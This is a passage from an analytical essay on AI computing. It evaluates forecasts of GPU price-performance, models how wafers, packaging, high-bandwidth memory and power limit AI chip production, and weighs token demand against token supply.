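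That 2022 study then measured the trend in 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that the number of 32-bit operations per second per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs that researchers had used in machine learning and 2.95 years for the best-value GPUs on sale each month. Epoch AI considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible. A later Epoch AI study of machine-learning hardware found a doubling time of 2.1 years.

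Other estimates of how fast the price of computing falls differ more widely. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* found that the lowest price of 32-bit computing was falling by 17% a year. CSET's *AI and Compute* projected the cost of training by assuming that computing per dollar doubles every four years, or every two at the fastest. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, from 2023, fitted a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking and had already reached 0.93 years.

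The table extends each rate forward and compares it with the nearest available measure of what happened. The 16-bit outcome is the refitted trend for 2023 to 2025. The 32-bit outcome is based on the launch prices and performance of Nvidia's top gaming cards. The RTX 4090 launched in 2022 at $1,599 and performs about 83 trillion operations per second, while the RTX 5090 launched in 2025 at $1,999 and performs 105 trillion.

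| Forecast or trend | Predicted growth per year | Outcome | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (2019) | 20% | About 1% (32-bit) | Chipmakers put their effort into matrix units |
| Cotra (2020) | 32% | 40% (16-bit) | The period includes the switch to Blackwell |
| CSET | 19%, at most 41% | 40% (16-bit) | The main assumption was close to the slow pace of the 2010s |
| Epoch AI (2022) | 33% | About 1% (32-bit) | As for AI Impacts |
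| *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth* | 111% and rising | About 1% (32-bit) | A curve fitted to a century of computers, extended to one kind of chip |

Epoch AI's 2022 estimate was much too high for the arithmetic it measured and somewhat too low for the arithmetic that AI uses. Anyone who applied it to AI chips did fairly well because two errors offset each other. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stopped getting cheaper, while matrix units and shorter number formats made up for it and more. (A single pair of gaming cards is thin evidence, but data-centre chips look similar. Nvidia rates the GB200 at 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second outside its matrix units, only 19% more than the H100, and charges more for it.)

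Cotra's rate has held up well. The 40% outcome overstates the error because the three years happen to include a large jump. From the A100 of 2020 to the GB200 of late 2024, 16-bit computing per dollar rose about 2.8-fold, doubling roughly every three years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also judges Cotra "pretty close" on the price of computing. The forecast that depended on this price was still wrong, mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Cotra's figure was about 30% a year, while the review uses an estimate of 200%.

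Cotra's starting level was less accurate than the rate of progress. Cotra assumed 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per dollar in 2025. An H100 that costs $26,000 and runs at a third of its peak 16-bit speed for three years delivers about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, three times as many. Servers, networking and electricity might double the cost, but the assumption would still be too low by a factor of 1.5. Cotra also capped progress at 10²⁴ operations per dollar. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the central energy limit allows only about 10²² at 16 bits, even if the chips are free. Reaching the cap would require much cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip.

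According to Astral Codex Ten, Hobbhahn criticized the report for using a single number for the halving time of computing prices instead of a range that changes over time. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risks did give ranges. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* infers their halving times from predictions for 2024 and 2050. The median forecast from superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, implied a halving time of 4.1 years, with a range from 2.6 to 7.5. Chips have improved faster than that so far, but most of the forecast period is still to come.

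### What 20%, 49% and 80% a year would mean by 2030

At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 2.32 times as much computing as an H100 at $26,000, so one H100's worth cost about $11,200. The table extends this to the end of 2030, in 2025 dollars:

| Growth per year | Gain in five years | Price of one H100's worth | H100s' worth for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5-fold | $4,500 | 220,000 |
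| 49% | 7.3-fold | $1,520 | 660,000 |
| 80% | 19-fold | $590 | 1.7 million |

Including the cost of electricity narrows the gap between the three cases. A GB300 rated at 1,400 watts uses about $1,600 of electricity over five years for each H100's worth of computing. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, a chip bought at the end of 2030 will use about $450 for the same amount of computing. The combined cost of chip and electricity then falls by a factor of 2.6 in the slow case, 6.5 in the middle case and 12 in the fast case. In the fast case, electricity costs three quarters as much as the chip, so further cuts in chip prices would reduce the combined cost much less.

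Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how likely these rates are. Their method estimates the trend from only the first and last quarters, which gives 40% a year instead of 49%. The quarterly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.096. With 11 past changes and 20 quarters to forecast, the 90% interval for the gain by the end of 2030 runs from 1.5-fold to 20-fold, or from 8% to 82% a year. All three cases fall within this interval, though 80% is very near the upper limit. The true range is probably wider because the shocks clearly aren't independent. When Blackwell arrived, there were three quarters of very fast growth in a row.

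Counting chip generations narrows the range somewhat. Between the H100 at its early 2023 price and the GB300 in late 2025, TPP per dollar rose 2.9-fold. Growth of 49% a year would require almost two more steps of that size by the end of 2030, 80% almost three, and 20% less than one. But a factor of 1.5 in that step came from the GB300's extra speed at 4 bits, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for even shorter number formats. Two more steps without that factor would raise TPP per dollar 3.7-fold, or 30% a year. That is close to the long-run trend of 32% and is a better central guess for 2030 than 49%, unless designers find another source of speed as large as shorter number formats have been.

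## Forecasting how many AI chips can be made

The supply limit that holds back Huawei applies to the world's AI chips as a whole. To estimate it, a physical version of the cost model counts wafers and memory stacks instead of dollars. Chips need logic wafers, packaging, memory and power, and whichever of these runs out first limits the number in use:

chips per year = the smallest of W × g × y / d, P × p × y, H × y / s, and E / e.

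W is the supply of logic wafers, g the number of good dies on each, and d the number of dies per chip. P is the supply of packaging wafers and p the number of packages on each. H is the supply of HBM stacks and s the number per chip. E is the power that new data centres can provide and e the power each chip needs. The share of packages that work is y, which reduces the first three limits by the same proportion because a failed package wastes its dies and memory.

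### Which input ran out in 2025

Suppose the world's entire 2025 supply of each component had gone into Nvidia's B300, which has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Epoch AI estimates that factories made 2.4 million wafers in the 5nm family that year and that buyers spent $35 billion on HBM. Its figures for TSMC's monthly capacity imply about 645,000 packaging wafers. As in the earlier B200 estimate, the example assumes 64 dies per wafer with a 60% yield, 14 packages per packaging wafer, and memory at about $15 per gigabyte. It also assumes that 90% of packages work.

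| Input | Supply in 2025 | One unit of supply makes | B300s possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 5nm family | 2.4 million | 19 chips | 42 million |
| Packaging wafers | 645,000 | 14 chips | 8.1 million |
| HBM stacks of 36 GB | 65 million | 1/8 of a chip | 7.3 million |

Memory is the limit here, but packaging capacity is nearly as tight. A 20% increase in HBM supply would allow only 11% more B300s before packaging capacity ran out. Doubling the supply of logic wafers would not increase the number of B300s.

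The result also depends on the chip. The B200 has the same dies but only 192 GB of memory, so the same HBM supply would be enough for 10.9 million chips, but packaging would limit production to 8.1 million. With these supplies, memory is the limit only for chips with more than about 260 GB.

The main shortage shifted from packaging to memory during 2025, as Nvidia moved from the B200 to the B300. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in the first quarter of that year and 84% in the last. It also estimates that their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stayed between 64% and 68% throughout 2024 and reached 97% by the last quarter of 2025.

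Power probably wasn't the limit on that scale of production. At 1,400 watts each, 7.3 million B300s would draw about 10 gigawatts (GW), or 15 GW if servers, networking and cooling add half as much again. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count more than 24 GW of data centres in an advanced stage of construction for delivery in 2027, at just 40 campuses. That would be enough for about 11 million B300s. They warn that the shortage could move from data centres to chips. (They also sell the data behind this count, so outsiders can't easily check it.)

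Epoch AI expects advanced-node logic capacity to become a more serious bottleneck as AI chips move to 3nm. At the yields in the example, ten million Rubins would need about 580,000 3nm wafers. That is 28–30% of TSMC's annual 3nm output at its mid-2026 rate, which was already too low to meet demand.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nvidia doesn't publish regular sales figures for each chip, so Epoch AI works backwards from its revenue:

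chips sold = revenue from AI computing × share from that chip / average price.

The revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts, the shares mostly from comments on its earnings calls, and the prices from press reports and analysts. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the estimate is about 10% too low.

Nvidia has provided one good test of Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang said the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and three million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is only 2% too low, but it counts too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells. Since a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the model's estimate of computing power is about 7% too low.

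Huang also said that the four million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would mean five million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Epoch AI chose prices between $26,000 and $31,000, partly because some of that revenue may come from servers sold with the chips.

The margins of error are wider for chips that companies design for themselves. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's 90% interval is 580,000 to 797,000 for Nvidia's H100 and H200, but 184,000 to 443,000 for one of Google's TPUs. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates and warns readers not to take its own intervals too literally.

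To estimate how much packaging and memory each company uses, Epoch AI shifts these sales figures back eight to ten weeks, because factories use the components before the designer sells the chip. It adds chips still in inventory, then converts the total into wafers and memory using assumed yields. The component figures can't independently confirm the number of chips, because any error in the sales figures carries over into them.

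Outside estimates provide a better check. For 2024, JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia's packaging used 192,000 wafers, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. For Google's TPUs, JP Morgan estimated 70,000 and Epoch AI 51,000, although JP Morgan's figure may include other companies' chips.

Yearly figures are also more reliable than quarterly ones, which depend on guesses about when factories used each part. But even yearly figures can change. Epoch AI revised its estimate of the four designers' share of packaging in 2025 from above 90% to 87%.

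### More chips or better chips

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by July 2026.

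Epoch AI's quarterly sales data and its totals for October 2025 allow a rough split of the growth for Nvidia's main chips. The table leaves out versions that Nvidia weakened for sale in China. The 2025 figures cover January to October, and the table compares monthly averages.

| Growth in Nvidia's main AI chips | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold | × 3.3 | × 2.5 |
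| Number of chips | × 2.7 | × 1.3 |
| Computing power per chip | × 1.3 | × 2.0 |
| Number of logic dies | × 2.8 | × 2.1 |
| Computing power per die | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |

If we count dies, most of the growth in 2025 came from making more silicon. Each die improved by only about a fifth in both years. If we count chips instead, most of the growth came from better chips, because a Blackwell contains two large dies and a Hopper contains one.

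Dies are the more useful unit for forecasting supply, because each die uses wafer area and packaging capacity. TSMC's packaging output roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, growing about as fast as Nvidia's die output.

Google's chip shipments also grew in both number and power per chip. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that shipments rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. This means each chip was about 20% more powerful on average.

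Packaging will make 2.5-fold growth harder to sustain. According to industry reports used by Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity will reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from about 70,000 a year earlier. Total output for the year would then be about 1.6 times that of 2025. Even if AI chips used all of it, computing power could grow 2.5-fold only if each packaged die provided about 1.4 times as much computing power, which is twice the recent rate of improvement. Rubin may achieve that for a while because it moves to a denser process.

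### What earlier forecasts assumed

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be feasible by the end of the decade, exceeding GPT-4 in compute by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The study projected that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year, in line with plans to expand packaging and HBM production. By 2030, a developer would then have between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents for training, with a central estimate of 100 million. The study found that power was a tighter limit than chips.

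Production has so far grown near the top of that range. Packaging output roughly doubled in 2025 and spending on HBM rose by 94%, although packaging is growing more slowly in 2026.

The forecast would hold even if growth slowed sharply. At a third of its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10²¹ operations in six months, so the run would need about 38 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total sold by about the end of 2025 at more than 15 million. If that total grows by only 70% a year, it will pass 210 million by the end of 2030. A developer with a fifth of the world's chips could then complete the run by using all of them for six months.

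Sustaining growth of 2.5-fold a year until 2030 would be much harder because of the power required. The chips sold by the end of 2025 draw over 10 GW, before counting servers and cooling. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the chips' total power draw would still grow 1.9-fold a year, reaching about 270 GW in 2030. Ontiveros and colleagues count 60 GW of data centres under construction. With growth of 70% a year, the chips would need only about 40 GW in 2030.

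The compute forecast published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That is about 2.25-fold a year, of which a factor of 1.65 would come from making more chips and 1.35 from making better ones.

The world total is roughly on course. It was 15 million at the end of 2025 and would need to grow 2.6-fold a year to reach 100 million on time, which matches its growth in the year to mid-2026. The assumed split fits less well. In 2025, Nvidia's production grew 1.3-fold counted in chips and 2.1-fold counted in dies, so the assumed growth of 1.65-fold was too high for chips and too low for dies.

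A third projection, also from 2025, extrapolated from the past growth of more than 500 AI supercomputers and did not model the supply of components. The performance of the leading system had been doubling every nine months, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. On that trend, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power.

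Growth since then has been faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because one data centre can hold several supercomputers. Doubling every nine months from the 200,000 H100-equivalents of February 2025 would have given just under a million by November 2026, and Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million.

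The largest site can keep doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, only by taking a bigger share of the world's chips, because chip sales are growing more slowly. Its share would rise from about 3% now to about 8% in 2030, which is possible if enough power is available in one place. The 40 campuses that Ontiveros and colleagues describe average 0.6 GW each, so a 9 GW site would be fifteen times the average.

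AI developers have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as total production. A forecast that extended their recent growth without checking it against the total supply would eventually give them more chips than exist.

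### Why supply responds slowly

Packaging capacity roughly doubled in a year, but new memory and logic factories take several years to build and equip. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, although customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and for the lithography machines.

Manufacturers also worry about building too much. Suppose a memory maker has to decide on a factory three years before it opens. By then it will need almost 16 times its current capacity if demand grows 2.5-fold a year, but only 3.4 times if demand grows by 50% a year. If it prepared for the faster growth and got the slower, 78% of its capacity would sit idle while it still paid for the machines. If it built too little, it would sell everything it made, probably at high prices. So it makes sense for manufacturers to build for less than the most optimistic forecast.

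AI companies face the same choice when they order computing power. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that data centres take a year or two to build. At the time, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If growth continued at that rate, Anthropic could justify buying enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue at the end of 2027. But if the growth came a year late, Anthropic would have a tenth of the planned revenue and still owe the full bill.

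Epoch AI points out that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so producing computing power much faster would require dramatic changes to the economy.

### Whether demand is outrunning supply

Sevilla compared the two in tokens, and estimated how many output tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

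For each batch of requests, the model estimates how long the arithmetic will take and how long moving data from memory will take. The two can overlap, so the batch takes as long as the slower one. For a rack of 72 GB200s whose users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user, while moving data takes 869 milliseconds plus half a millisecond per user. Adding users therefore raises total output until there are about 870, after which arithmetic is the limit.

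Real systems fall short of this. Sevilla fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. With those corrections, the answer depends heavily on how much text each request contains:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
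| 128,000 | 500 million |

Demand is harder to estimate. One estimate assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as people at Meta and Apple do, which gives 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. This could be too high, because some employees use tokens for the sake of it. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* describes a Silicon Valley craze for "tokenmaxxing", in which workers compete to use the most tokens.

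Sevilla estimates that supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year. For requests with 128,000 tokens, which resemble the work of coding agents, demand would overtake supply by the end of 2026, if it hadn't already. For short requests, it would do so between mid-2027 and the end of 2029. Including the other 60% of the world's chips would delay these dates by less than a year.

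The tenfold growth is the weakest part of this comparison. It comes from the number of tokens Google and other providers have processed, which their chips limit. If tokens grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, the rest must have come from smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle. The figures therefore don't show that demand for large models is growing tenfold a year. Sevilla acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens.

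The rise in chip rental prices during 2026 is more direct evidence of a shortage, since customers were paying more for the same chips. Sevilla expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. A forecast of chip production therefore isn't enough to predict how many people will have access to a given level of AI.
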